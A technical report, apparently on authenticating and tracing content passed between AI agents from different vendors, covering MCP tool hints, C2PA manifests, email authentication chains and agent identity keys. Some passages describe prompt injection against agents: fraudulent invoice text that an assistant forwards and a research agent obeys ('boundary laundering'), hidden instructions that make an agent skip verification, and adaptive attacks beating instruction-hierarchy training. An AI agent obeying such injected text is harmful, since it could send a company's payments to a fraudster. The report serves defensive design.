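Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification. Whether releasing private data is acceptable depends heavily on the recipient and the occasion, so they prefer to ask about each transfer.

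When content crosses between companies, the receiver should decide what to endorse, since it bears the loss. Vendor B's "trusted" mark on the account number would mean only that the number met vendor B's policy. Costa and colleagues describe an integrity label that would work better between companies. It lists everyone who could have written to the data, and the join of two labels combines their lists. The assistant could then apply its own rule to a label that listed, for example, the supplier and an unknown web author.

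### Tool hints in MCP

MCP has had a small vocabulary for describing tools since March 2025. According to Model Context Protocol, a tool definition can include four yes-or-no hints:

| Hint | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
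| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The defaults are set for the worst case. Vendor C's mail search would be read-only and open-world, so the research agent could call it without asking but should be suspicious of the results. If a payment tool isn't idempotent, the assistant should avoid retrying a call that timed out, since it might pay the supplier twice.

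MCP's maintainers disagreed from the start about how clients should treat annotations that may be false. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. The specification eventually called all annotations hints and required clients to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server.

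The case for hints is that many servers are honest and many companies run their own. A policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules to each call, can combine hints with other signals and, for example, block open-world tools once a session has read private data. This works even if some hints are false. Model Context Protocol also recommends network controls or a sandbox for companies that need a guarantee.

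The order of the labels suggests a way to combine the two views. A client can accept a hint from any source if it makes the client more careful, because a false one causes only inconvenience. It should accept a hint that makes it less careful, such as "read-only", only from a server it has reason to trust.

In March 2026, Model Context Protocol described the use of hints as uneven. By October, Nuri (2025), a developer who updates his blog post on the subject, found that most of the clients he checked acted on them. Anthropic's connector directory and OpenAI's plugin review now require hints.

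### SEP-1913

The existing hints describe the tool, but a single search with the mail tool may return both a contract and a fraudster's message. SEP-1913, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would label the results. Morrow's summary, in the discussion of *SEP-1862*, lists labels for sensitive data, private data, open-world content and suspected malicious activity, and a field for attribution. A server could label each email in a search result separately, and a client could pass the labels on with its next request.

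The propagation rules resemble Denning's joins. Sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall. A yes-or-no mark stays on once any input carries it, and the list of attributed sources grows as content passes between contexts. For the supplier payment, the mail tool could mark the supplier's email as open-world and name its mailbox as the source. If the research agent then called a payment tool, the request would carry both the mark and the source. After many calls, the attribution list could become long and reveal to one company whom another deals with.

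SEP-1862, a related proposal, would let a client query a tool about a call before making it. A tool that reads both public and private repositories could then return the right labels for the requested repository, information that SAMOS lacks.

The proposals have moved slowly. Model Context Protocol still listed SEP-1913 as a draft in July 2026, and Nuri reports that the latest specification keeps the 2025 tool annotations and their defaults. The GitHub user kapil8811 submitted a Python reference library to an experimental repository in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, but the maintainers had not merged it by April. Model Context Protocol advises developers who use experimental repositories to stay on a fixed version. The interest group discussing the proposals was also still asking whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

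Even if SEP-1913 were adopted, a dishonest server could omit the labels or write false ones, as it can with the existing hints. The proposal also covers only MCP, but the summary reaches the assistant over A2A, which has no agreed field for such labels.

### Training models to rank instructions

Model developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source, which needs no labels outside the model. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed an instruction hierarchy in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. The model learns from examples to ignore a lower-ranked instruction that conflicts with a higher one.

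The "No CaMeL" column in the results above is a recent measure of how well models resist injection without outside enforcement. GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 injections and Fable 5 followed 1.5%, compared with 36.1% for the older GPT-4.1. These figures can't isolate the effect of hierarchy training, because providers combine several methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite followed only 2.1%, but this may partly be because it was too weak to carry out many of the attacks, as it completed only 27.8% of the harmless tasks.

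The zero for GPT-5.5 applies to one known set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large public competition, published in March 2026, in which attackers had some success against every frontier model tested. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against hierarchy training combined with StruQ, a method that trains models to keep instructions and data apart. Newer models have become harder to fool with standard attacks, but a company that makes many payments would have to plan for an attacker who keeps trying.

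The ranking also depends on the software assigning each text the right role. A2A gives the assistant's messages the user role, so a well-trained research agent would obey them as it would obey a user, including any sentence the assistant copied from an invoice. Boundary laundering exploits this obedience.

An instruction hierarchy also does not cover false statements, such as the fraudster's claim that the supplier's old account has closed. An integrity label would still mark the new account number as untrusted.

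## How well does C2PA, the media provenance standard, fit agent exchanges?

Agents from different companies have no agreed format for passing on signed provenance, but publishers of photographs and video do. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching a signed history, known publicly as Content Credentials, to a media file. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the standard draws on earlier projects at Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft, and Leica released the first consumer camera to support it in October 2023. The current version, 2.4, covers images, video, audio, PDFs and common Office files, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

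### How a manifest works

C2PA calls each signed record a manifest. In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) gives a manifest three parts:

- The assertions are statements about the file, such as which camera took a photo or which edits someone made.
- The claim lists the assertions with a hash of each, so nobody can change one unnoticed.
- The claim signature covers the claim, and a certificate links the signing key to a named signer.

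One assertion must be a hard binding, which is a hash of the file's contents. The manifest usually sits inside the file, so the hash has to skip the manifest's bytes. Changing any other byte makes the check fail.

Suppose a newspaper crops a photo. Its editing software keeps the camera's manifest and adds a second one, which names the original photo as an ingredient and includes a hash of the camera's manifest. A reader can then follow the history back to the camera and check each signature. Only the newest manifest has a hash that matches the cropped file, so checking the photo hash in the camera's manifest requires the original photo.

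### Prompts and sources as ingredients

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (July 2026) explains how to record the work of AI models. The first action in a manifest must be "created" or "opened", and later actions describe edits. An action can include the time, the software and a source type, which shows whether a model or a person did the work. A separate AI-disclosure assertion must include the type of model and can add its name and the level of human oversight.

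An ingredient can relate to the new file in three ways:

| Relationship | Meaning | Example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| `parentOf` | Someone opened this file and edited it | A draft contract that the agent revises |
| `componentOf` | Someone placed this file inside the new one | A chart that the agent inserts into a report |
| `inputTo` | This material went into a computation, such as a model call | The emails behind a summary |

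The `inputTo` relationship is the most useful for agents. It can cover prompts, reference material and settings such as a random seed, which the signer embeds as JSON. If an input has its own manifest, the new manifest should link to that manifest. If the input has none, the validator records its provenance as unknown but doesn't reject the file.

Following this guidance, vendor B's manifest for the summary in the supplier payment would look like this:

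| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Hard binding | A hash of the summary's text |
| Action | "Created", with the time, the name and version of the research agent, and a source type |
| AI disclosure | The model's type and name, and the level of human oversight |
| First input | The assistant's request, embedded as a text prompt |
| Next three inputs | The three emails, each linked to a manifest from vendor C if there is one |
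| Last input | The model's settings, as JSON |
| Claim and signature | Hashes of all these parts, signed with vendor B's key |

The assistant would learn much more from this than from anything A2A carries today. If vendor C had signed a manifest for each email, the assistant could check those signatures too, but it still couldn't tell which email supplied the account number.

C2PA can also link an action or an ingredient to part of a file, such as paragraphs 3 to 5 of a PDF section. If ordinary code had copied the account number from the second email, vendor B could record which passage came from that email.

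The source types fit less well because they come from image editing. One is for files that a model created without using existing media as primary inputs, another is for files that a model improved, and a third is for composites. A summary of three emails fits none of these. Vendor B would probably choose the first, although the emails were clearly the summary's primary inputs.

C2PA also relies on the signer to provide complete information. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), researchers signed two manifests for AI-generated images with the same key. One named the image model and declared the AI origin. The other named a photo editor and left out the source type, which required no forged signature. C2PA's July paper lists the source type among the minimum contents for AI-generated files, but the paper is guidance. If a manifest presents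 the image as a photographer's edit, a validator can't detect the omission. Vendor B could omit the third email from its list of inputs in the same way.

### Plain text and JSON

A photo file has room for a manifest, but a two-sentence summary is only a string of characters. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report from January, wrote that C2PA metadata worked only for limited kinds of text, such as Office documents and PDFs. Version 2.4 goes further and has three methods for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a library from a company that says it wrote C2PA's text specification, supports all three:

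| Kind of text | Where the manifest goes |
|---|---|
| Plain text | In invisible characters after the visible text |
| Source code, Markdown, YAML or XML | In a marked block inside a comment or header, as a link or in full |
| Web pages | In a tag in the page's head, as a link or in full |

The invisible characters are Unicode's variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of a symbol. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte value. Each takes up three or four bytes in the usual text encoding, so a 4,213-byte manifest would add as much as 17 kilobytes to the summary. The assistant's software should remove these characters before the model reads the text, because they would waste space in the model's context. A security filter might delete them anyway, since attackers also hide instructions in invisible characters.

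Encypher reports that the characters survive copying and pasting. What happens to the provenance depends on how much text someone copies:

- The whole text keeps its manifest, and the hash still matches.
- The first sentence alone has no manifest, because the invisible characters come at the end.
- The last sentence may keep the manifest, but the hash no longer matches.
- Two signed texts joined together contain two manifests, which Encypher's validator reports as an error.

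Agents constantly excerpt and join texts, so these failures would be routine. A model that rewrote the summary would also almost certainly fail to reproduce thousands of invisible characters.

JSON, the format agents use most, is harder still. It has no comments to hold a marked block, and invisible characters after the closing bracket would make it invalid. Vendor B could put the signed summary inside a JSON string or send the manifest separately. C2PA suggests an external repository for formats that can't hold a manifest, and an A2A message could carry one as an extra part, but the two vendors would have to agree on how to match a manifest to its text. C2PA's ordinary data hash also covers the exact bytes, so verification fails if a gateway reorders the JSON fields, as it does with HTTP Message Signatures.

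### The trust list and conformance programme

A validator can give two positive results. "Valid" means that the manifest and the file are intact. "Trusted" means that, in addition, the signer's certificate comes through a certificate authority that C2PA has accepted onto its Trust List. Anyone can produce a valid manifest with their own certificate, so an agent that checks only for "valid" could accept a manifest from a fraudster.

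Even "trusted" is a judgement only about the signer. As *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out, C2PA doesn't prove that content truthfully represents real events.

C2PA's conformance programme checks the generators that create manifests, the validators that read them, and certificate authorities. It began on 4 June 2025, and by 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. In February 2026, C2PA claimed that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. The figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest most implementations have not been through the programme. Young and colleagues add that the programme now assigns security levels to signing certificates, so a validator could distinguish a well-protected key from one in an ordinary offline device.

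### What social platforms do with credentials

A manifest helps only if it reaches the receiver. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this on four platforms on 21 September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools. Software could detect provenance signals in 15 of the files, including C2PA manifests, ordinary metadata and invisible watermarks. They uploaded the files from empty accounts and checked for AI labels after 24 hours.

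The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. All four labelled every file from Google's Gemini. TikTok and YouTube missed the files from OpenAI, although OpenAI's tools embed C2PA metadata and both platforms list it among their detection methods. An earlier test by the publication Indicator found lower rates, including 14% on Instagram, but it used different files and a different set of platforms.

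The researchers then downloaded the files they could and found that most of the original signals were gone. The remaining signals were ones that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. Rijsbosch and colleagues don't say how many files lost their manifests, and the study is small and not yet peer-reviewed. Still, it distinguishes labelling an image from preserving its manifest. A platform can read a manifest, show the right label and then discard the manifest, so an agent that later downloads the image can rely only on the platform's claim about its origin.

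TikTok consistently embeds its own C2PA data when it labels a file, so a later receiver can verify TikTok's label but not the original generator's signature. A gateway that re-signs a message has a similar effect.

Honest content also loses its manifest, so a missing one is weak evidence of fraud. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that credentials can deter removal only if checkers treat their absence as suspicious. That requires a fairly stable and centralised setting in which most content has credentials and everyone preserves them. Social media does not meet these conditions, but a few companies with contracts could come close. Vendor A could refuse any summary from vendor B that arrived without a manifest, which makes manifest removal a smaller problem between agents than on social platforms.

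### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA has a way to reconnect a file with a manifest it has lost:

1. The publisher hides an identifier in the image as an invisible watermark and stores the manifest in a repository.
2. A platform strips the embedded manifest.
3. A validator reads the identifier from the image and retrieves the manifest from the repository.

A fingerprint, a value computed from the picture or sound itself, can also lead to the manifest without any hidden data. Young and colleagues consider combining a signed manifest with a watermark a promising way to get reliable results, but they don't think fingerprints are dependable enough. C2PA warns that people can sometimes remove or fake watermarks.

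This works for images because a photo has millions of pixels that software can alter slightly without anyone noticing. A text watermark usually relies on word choice. Suppose, generously, that vendor B's model could hide one bit in each word. A 40-word summary would then hold 40 bits. If the model repeated each bit ten times so that the identifier survived some editing, only four bits would remain, enough to distinguish 16 messages. The account number couldn't carry any hidden data, since changing a digit would change the payment. Young and colleagues report that all text watermarks are vulnerable to paraphrasing and become less reliable in short texts.

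Fingerprints would be dangerous for messages that contain bank details. They are designed to match despite small changes, so that a resized photo still matches its original. A fraudster's copy of a genuine email with one account number changed might therefore match the genuine email's manifest.

### C2PA products for agents

*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, describes C2PA's contribution as linking a particular agent to its output. On 28 May 2026, Digimarc (2026), a watermarking and authentication company, announced an MCP server for this purpose, with tools to stamp content with a C2PA-based seal, verify it, log it and retrieve its history. According to Digimarc, the server issues a seal only if the agent's identity, the integrity of the content and the timing of the request meet set criteria. Digimarc can also add a watermark in case the metadata is lost.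 The first release was for selected partners.

In June, Digimarc announced integrations with LangChain, Salesforce Agentforce, Microsoft Copilot Studio and other agent platforms. It also described a verification service, which gives the agent a trust verdict, and a "Lineage Vault", which keeps each item's history. Neither announcement includes test results, so these are a vendor's claims.

Digimarc's product chief, Ken Sickles, says the runtime has to enforce provenance, but an MCP server offers tools for the agent to call. If the model decides when to call them, a hidden instruction could make it skip verification, so the agent's software should make the calls itself. Digimarc's stated criteria also don't cover whether the content is correct.

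*aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes receipts for agent actions, avoids embedded C2PA manifests because screenshots and messaging platforms remove them. It uses a visible, error-corrected code instead, which survived screenshots and cropping better than embedded watermarks did. The code helps when people share pictures of receipts, but agents can forward the original data.

### Which parts agents could use

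The ingredient graph would transfer well. Vendor A's payment order could list the summary as an input, and the summary's manifest could list the emails. Each company would sign only its own step, and the bank could follow the links. PROV describes similar relationships but has no built-in signatures.

The graph can grow quickly, however. A report merged from four others, each based on five documents, would come with 25 manifests including its own, or about 105 kilobytes at 4,213 bytes each. C2PA allows a signer to replace a branch of the history with a short statement of its source type. Vendor B might want to do this to protect its methods, but the assistant would then have to trust vendor B about everything in that branch.

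The signed edit history is also useful, especially for documents that several agents revise in turn. Each agent could record that it opened the previous version and which paragraphs it changed. These records form a chain of custody as long as every program that handles the file adds its manifest. A program that passed the file on unchanged would leave no entry.

File binding works poorly for messages, for the reasons above. C2PA manifests also remain valid indefinitely, which is right for a news photograph but risky for bank details, because suppliers close accounts. The standard parts of a manifest described here don't include a recipient or a single-use number, because publishers want anyone to be able to view a photo at any time. Vendor B could add both in custom fields, but other vendors' software wouldn't be written to check them.

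C2PA is also designed for a person to weigh the evidence. Its validators present the history to a viewer, and its guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance is good or bad. The assistant needs a definite rule, such as one that lets it pay only if the account number comes from a document the supplier signed. A program can read C2PA's validation results, but the company would have to write that rule.

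Finally, a camera or an editing program signs a finished file once, often with a timestamp from an outside authority. Agents may exchange many short messages during one task, and waiting for a timestamp on each would slow them down. C2PA (2025) chose established standards such as X.509 certificates and the binary formats CBOR and JUMBF, so software built around JSON would need additional libraries. Size is less of an obstacle, since Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages are also several kilobytes each. The specification has session keys for live video, where signing can't wait for a finished file, and a similar method might suit a stream of agent messages.

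For now, C2PA fits the files that agents pass along better than the messages they write. If the supplier issued its invoice as a signed PDF containing the account number, vendors B and C could forward the file unchanged. The assistant could then check the supplier's signature and read the number from the invoice instead of relying on vendor B's summary. It would still need to establish which key belongs to the supplier.

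## What does email show about authentication through forwarders?

The signature on a supplier's invoice stays valid only if nobody edits the file before it reaches the assistant. Email forwarders often edit signed messages, usually for honest reasons, and engineers have spent more than a decade trying to keep authentication working when this happens.

### SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Anyone can write any address in the "From" line of an email. Three standards help the receiving mail server detect forgeries. All three rely on records that a domain's owner publishes in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names.

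- **SPF** lists the servers that may send mail for a domain. The receiver looks up the domain in the envelope sender, a return address that the servers exchange during delivery and readers rarely see. It then checks whether the connecting server is on that domain's list.
- **DKIM** adds a signature over selected headers, such as "From" and "Subject", and a hash of the body. The receiver fetches the signing domain's public key from the DNS.
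- **DMARC** connects these checks to the sender that the reader sees. An email passes if SPF or DKIM passes for the domain in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask receivers to quarantine or reject email that fails.

The current DMARC specification, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), became an IETF Proposed Standard in May 2026.

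A DMARC pass is little evidence that the sender is honest. A fraudster who registers `supp1ier.example`, with a digit in place of a letter, can pass all three checks for his own domain. The checks also don't show whether a person or an AI agent wrote the email.

### One email through a mailing list

Suppose a clerk at `supplier.example` announces new bank details on a mailing list for the supplier's customers. The list adds "[Customers]" to the subject and a two-line footer to the body, then sends the email to every subscriber, including the company.

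| Check | When the list receives the email | When the company receives it | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPF | Passes for `supplier.example` | Passes for `lists.example` | The list uses its own server and its own return address |
| DKIM | Passes for `supplier.example` | Fails | The tag changes a signed header, and the footer changes the body |
| DMARC | Passes | Fails | The "From" line still names `supplier.example`, but neither check passes for that domain |

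If the supplier has asked receivers to reject emails that fail DMARC, the company's server may refuse a genuine email. The list could add its own DKIM signature, but that would authenticate `lists.example`, and DMARC requires a match with the supplier's domain.

DKIM lets a signer cover only the first part of the body, so adding a footer doesn't have to break the signature. But anyone could then append text to a signed email, and a tag added to the subject line would still make verification fail.

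Automatic forwarding causes less damage if the forwarder leaves the email unchanged. If the forwarder keeps the supplier's return address, SPF fails because the forwarder's server isn't on the supplier's list. The DKIM signature remains valid, though, so DMARC passes. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (Adams and Levine, 2026) points out that senders can't realistically list every possible forwarder in their SPF records.

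This became a serious problem for mailing lists in April 2014, when Yahoo and then AOL asked receivers to reject any email that used their domains and failed DMARC. Spammers had been forging Yahoo and AOL addresses, and the policies made this harder. But when a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, other providers also rejected the copies the list sent to subscribers. Some list software took these rejections as a sign that the subscribers' addresses were dead and suspended those subscribers. *DMARC Indirect Email Interop Issues* (Martin, 2016) describes the impact of such policies as potentially significant for a subset of email traffic.

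Some mailing lists stopped adding tags and footers. Others replaced the author's address in the "From" line with their own, so DMARC passed for the list's domain. That got the email delivered, but the receiver could no longer verify who wrote it and had to trust the list to identify the author. Similarly, if a gateway replaces a tool's signature with its own, the receiver has to trust the gateway about where the content came from.

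### ARC with two forwarders

The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) lets forwarders keep a record of the checks that their changes would break. Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, specify three headers that each forwarder adds:

1. The authentication results show which checks passed when the email arrived.
2. The message signature covers the email as it leaves, including the forwarder's changes.
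3. The seal is a signature over the forwarder's other two headers and all earlier ARC headers. It also states whether the chain was valid on arrival.

The three headers form a numbered set. Suppose the email goes from the mailing list to a security service, which replaces a link with a safer one and passes the email to the company:

| | Set 1, from the mailing list | Set 2, from the security service |
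|---|---|---|
| Results on arrival | SPF, DKIM and DMARC pass | DKIM and DMARC fail, but the ARC chain is valid |
| Message signature covers | The email with the tag and footer | The email with the tag, footer and new link |
| Seal covers | Set 1 | Sets 1 and 2 |
| Earlier chain, according to the seal | None | Valid |

The company's server first checks that the sets are complete and numbered without gaps. It then verifies the security service's message signature, which must match the email exactly as it arrived. The list's message signature no longer matches, because the service changed the link. The mismatch does not invalidate the chain, but it shows that someone changed the email after it left the list. Finally, the server verifies both seals.

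The company now has a valid record that DMARC passed when the list received the email. Its policy may allow it to accept the email despite the later failure. If any seal had failed, the company would have had to treat the email as if it had no ARC chain, and no later forwarder could have repaired the chain.

### Why the receiver must still judge each forwarder

A fraudster can run his own forwarder. He writes an email with the supplier's address in the "From" line, adds a false DMARC pass result, and signs everything with his own domain's key. The ARC chain is then valid even though the supplier never sent the email.

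The company can't repeat the check the forwarder claims to have made, because it never saw the email in its earlier form. Andersen and colleagues therefore compare a forwarder's results to testimony rather than hard evidence. They warn receivers to be suspicious of every forwarder, since even an honest one may have missed something or lost control of its server.

A dishonest server can also remove an earlier forwarder from an ARC chain. Each seal covers the sets up to that point but doesn't identify the next intended recipient. A server that handles the email after the security service could therefore delete the service's set 2 and add its own set with the same number. The list's seal would still verify because it covers only set 1.

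Adams and Levine summarise the main lesson of ARC as "Signatures Are Not Trust". They say ARC was useful within single organisations, where the operator already trusted its own servers. Some receivers also kept lists of outside forwarders whose results they accepted. But nobody built a reputation system that could cover forwarders across the internet, and receivers had different rules for handling broken chains and conflicting results. ARC could show who had changed an email but not what they had changed.

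They recommend that organisations stop deploying ARC across the internet and that the IETF reclassify it as "Historic". Azad (2026), in *DKIM2 (draft-ietf-dkim-dkim2-spec-01)*, reports that the IETF gave its DMARC working group a new charter in April 2026 solely for this purpose. In July, the IETF's record of *Reclassifying ARC as Historic* (2026) still showed only the first version of the working group's draft, from 22 April, and no approval, so ARC was still officially an experiment.

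### DKIM2

DKIM2, the proposed successor to DKIM, addresses two of ARC's weaknesses by having each signer name the next recipient and describe any changes. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)* (Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, 2026) specifies two kinds of header. One contains hashes of the current version of the email and, if somebody has changed it, instructions for restoring the previous version. The other contains a signature, a timestamp and the addresses that servers use to deliver the email.

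For the mailing-list email, the signatures would record these addresses:

| | Supplier's signature | Mailing list's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Return address | `clerk@supplier.example` | `bounces@lists.example` |
| Recipient | `customers@lists.example` | `invoices@company.example` |
| Version of the email | 1 | 2 |

The company checks that the list's return address belongs to the domain the supplier named as the recipient, and that the email arrived at the address named in the list's signature. A forwarder that receives mail at one domain and sends it from another can add an extra signature that names the second domain.

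These checks make replay attacks harder. With ordinary DKIM, a spammer can obtain one validly signed email and send copies to thousands of people. With DKIM2, the spammer would have to add a signature as an intermediary, which requires a key for a domain that the previous signer named. An intermediary that sends copies of an email to more than one address must also set a flag in its signature. An email fails verification if any of its signatures is more than 14 days old when the email arrives.

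The instructions for undoing changes are called recipes. If the original email had five lines of text, the list could describe its tag and footer like this:

`{"h":{"subject":[{"d":["New bank details"]}]},"b":[{"c":[1,5]}]}`

The first part restores the old subject. The second copies lines 1 to 5 of the body, which leaves out the footer. A list that added other signed headers would also have to include instructions for removing them.

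The company's server applies the recipe, hashes the result and compares those hashes with the supplier's originals. If they match and the supplier's signature is valid, the server can separate what the supplier wrote from what the list added. A change missing from the recipe would make the hashes differ.

A declared change can still be harmful. Suppose the list replaces account 4471 with 9920 and includes a recipe that restores 4471. The email passes DKIM2, which does not check whether declared changes are benign. The company's software would have to compare the two versions and reject the changed account number.

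Sometimes a forwarder can't or won't provide a recipe for the body, for example because it has removed malware. It can declare that the previous body is unrecoverable, but the email then fails full verification. Clayton and colleagues expect this to happen mostly between companies with a contract, such as a security service and its customer. The customer may accept the email, but if the customer forwards it, the next receiver might not.

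The 1 November 2026 version of DKIM2 was still a working-group draft. Its editors work at Yahoo, Google and Fastmail, which may help adoption, but PowerDMARC's *DKIM2 Explained* (2026) said in August that major mailbox providers did not yet support it. IETF's *DKIM2-BCP* (2026), a draft guide to using DKIM2, lists the future role of DMARC among its open questions.

### Applying this to agents

The mail tool in the supplier payment example could start with the checks that email servers already make. When the company's server receives the supplier's email, it can record the SPF, DKIM and DMARC results in a header. Vendor C could include them in the signed tool result to give the research agent more than an unverified "From" line. The tool should accept only the header added by the company's own server, because senders can insert a false one.

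Vendor B's platform could then record that vendor C's signature was valid when the email arrived, and sign this record together with the summary. The assistant would receive something like an ARC chain, even if vendor B kept the email private. The assistant would still have to trust vendor B's report of the check, just as an email receiver has to trust a forwarder's.

Naming the next recipient would be especially useful for tool results. In Sharif's MCPS, a signed result doesn't identify the intended customer, so a gateway could deliver it to the wrong one. DKIM2 compares only domains for earlier hops, but agents would need more precise names. Vendor B may run research agents for thousands of customers under one domain, so vendor C should name the specific customer and task.

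Recipes could help when a gateway makes small changes, such as adding a field or reordering JSON. They work less well when it removes personal data, because a recipe that restores the original would have to contain the deleted data, which every recipient could then read. The gateway would have to leave out the recipe, leaving the receiver to decide whether to trust the gateway.

Experience with reputation in ARC is fairly encouraging for companies that choose their agents in advance. A company that contracts with vendors A, B and C can keep a short list of signers and decide what to accept from each. Keeping such a list is much harder if the company's assistant finds new agents by reading their cards. The DNS could supply a key for an agent's domain, as it does for email, but the key wouldn't show whether the vendor was honest or competent.

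### When some hops don't take part

Even a good scheme produces few complete records if many programs don't support it. If each program supports it with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* programs in a chain support it with probability *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 90% support, four hops give

0.9<sup>4</sup> = 0.6561 ≈ 66%

| Support at each hop | 2 hops | 4 hops | 8 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
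| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 43% |
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 92% |

Support at each hop would need to be about 97.4% for 90% of four-hop chains to have complete records. The share of complete chains could be higher than calculated here if one vendor runs several of the hops, because its programs would probably adopt the scheme together.

Verification can still succeed when an email passes through a server that doesn't support the authentication protocol. If a server without ARC support forwards an email unchanged, the existing chain remains valid but has no record of that server. DKIM2 verification also still works if a server without DKIM2 support changes neither the email nor the delivery addresses. Mailing lists usually change both, so they have to support the protocol. Agents that summarise or translate content would have to do the same.

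Partial adoption also helps attackers. Like a missing C2PA manifest, a missing ARC chain is weak evidence of fraud, so a fraudster can omit the chain and look like an ordinary sender whose forwarder hasn't adopted ARC.

### Why a summary is different from a footer

A mailing list can give a short recipe for removing its footer because the message still contains the supplier's text. The research agent's summary may contain only an account number and a few words from the three emails, and many different emails could have led to the same summary.

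Vendor B could still write a recipe in DKIM2's format, but the recipe would have to discard the summary and insert the full text of an email, which would be equivalent to attaching the email. When a forwarder adds a footer, the receiver can see the entire change and decide whether it matters, but here a person or another model would still have to compare the summary with the email.

The summary also combines several sources, whereas ARC and DKIM2 follow one message along one path. Each of the three emails could have its own history, but an email can carry only one ARC chain, and DKIM2 numbers a message's versions in a single sequence. Agents would need a graph with several inputs, like C2PA's, and could use a DKIM2-style record for each path that leads to the model.

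## Who vouches for the keys when agents come from many vendors?

If vendor B signs its summary, the assistant needs vendor B's public key and a reason to believe that the key belongs to vendor B. Two companies with a contract can exchange keys directly. With ten vendors, each has to recognise the other nine, which makes 10 × 9 = 90 key relationships to maintain, and with 100 vendors there are 9,900. If every vendor replaces its key four times a year, the group of ten has to make 360 updates a year, and missing one could stop a genuine payment.

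A shared authority reduces this work because each vendor proves its identity to the authority once and installs the authority's key as a trust anchor. Ten vendors need ten enrolments and ten copies of one key, but they all depend on the authority's honesty and security.

### Web certificates and domain names

On the web, certificate authorities already vouch for keys. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a domain, for example by asking the applicant to put a random value in the domain's DNS records. It then signs a certificate that ties the applicant's key to the domain name. Vendor B could publish its signing keys on a page at `vendor-b.example` and use its certificate to protect that page.

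An attacker who takes over vendor B's domain account can get certificates for that domain, and one who takes over a certificate authority can issue them for almost any domain, because most software trusts every authority on its list to vouch for any domain. An attacker may not need to take over either, because he can get a valid certificate for a lookalike domain, as happens with email.

The authority can revoke a certificate by adding it to a public list, but this works only if receivers check the list. If they don't, the certificate's expiry limits the damage. According to Entrust's *Modernizing PKI for the Agentic Enterprise* (2026), the lifetime of public certificates is shrinking to 47 days, while a company's private authority can issue certificates that last only seconds. A thief who steals a key unnoticed at a random moment can use it for an average of 23.5 days if the certificate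 lasts 47 days, or 30 minutes if it lasts one hour.

Several projects extend domain names to agents. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in June that it intends to launch the Agent Name Service (ANS), which anchors an agent's identity in the DNS. SecureW2's *PKI for AI Agents* cites a survey in which 16% of organisations already gave agents their own certificates.

### SPIFFE

SPIFFE is an open standard for identifying running programs, suited to companies whose programs start and stop often. Each company runs its own authority for a trust domain, such as `vendor-b.example`. When a program starts, SPIFFE software on the machine checks properties that the program can't choose, such as the user account it runs under, and compares them with the company's records. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate for a name such as `spiffe://vendor-b.example/research-agent/prod`.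 The software renews the certificate automatically.

Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) lists the lack of such checks, known as workload attestation, as a gap in current agent systems. Without them, a service may accept a valid token but not know which program sent it.

Federation connects the trust domains of different companies. Vendor A downloads the public keys of vendor B's authority from an agreed address and refreshes them regularly. It accepts those keys only for names in vendor B's domain, so an attacker who breaks into vendor B's authority can't impersonate vendor C. Federating with vendor B also doesn't make vendor A accept programs from vendor B's other partners. Ten vendors that all work together would therefore still need 90 relationships, but software can handle the updates, and each vendor can add a thousand agents without telling the others.

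### Decentralized identifiers and MCP-I

A decentralized identifier (DID) is a name whose owner proves control of it with a private key, without needing an account at a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about a DID's owner, for example that an agent may spend up to $500 on a particular employee's behalf.

MCP-I applies decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and credentials to agents. The identity company Vouched donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation in March 2026. The foundation renamed it KYA-OS because it now extends well beyond MCP, according to the foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS*. Keisner and Hobbs, in *Why We Brought KYA-OS (formerly MCP-I) to DIF*, compare it to a power of attorney. The agent presents its own DID, a credential that identifies the person it acts for, and a credential that states what that person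 allows it to do. A service can check all three even if it has never dealt with the agent before.

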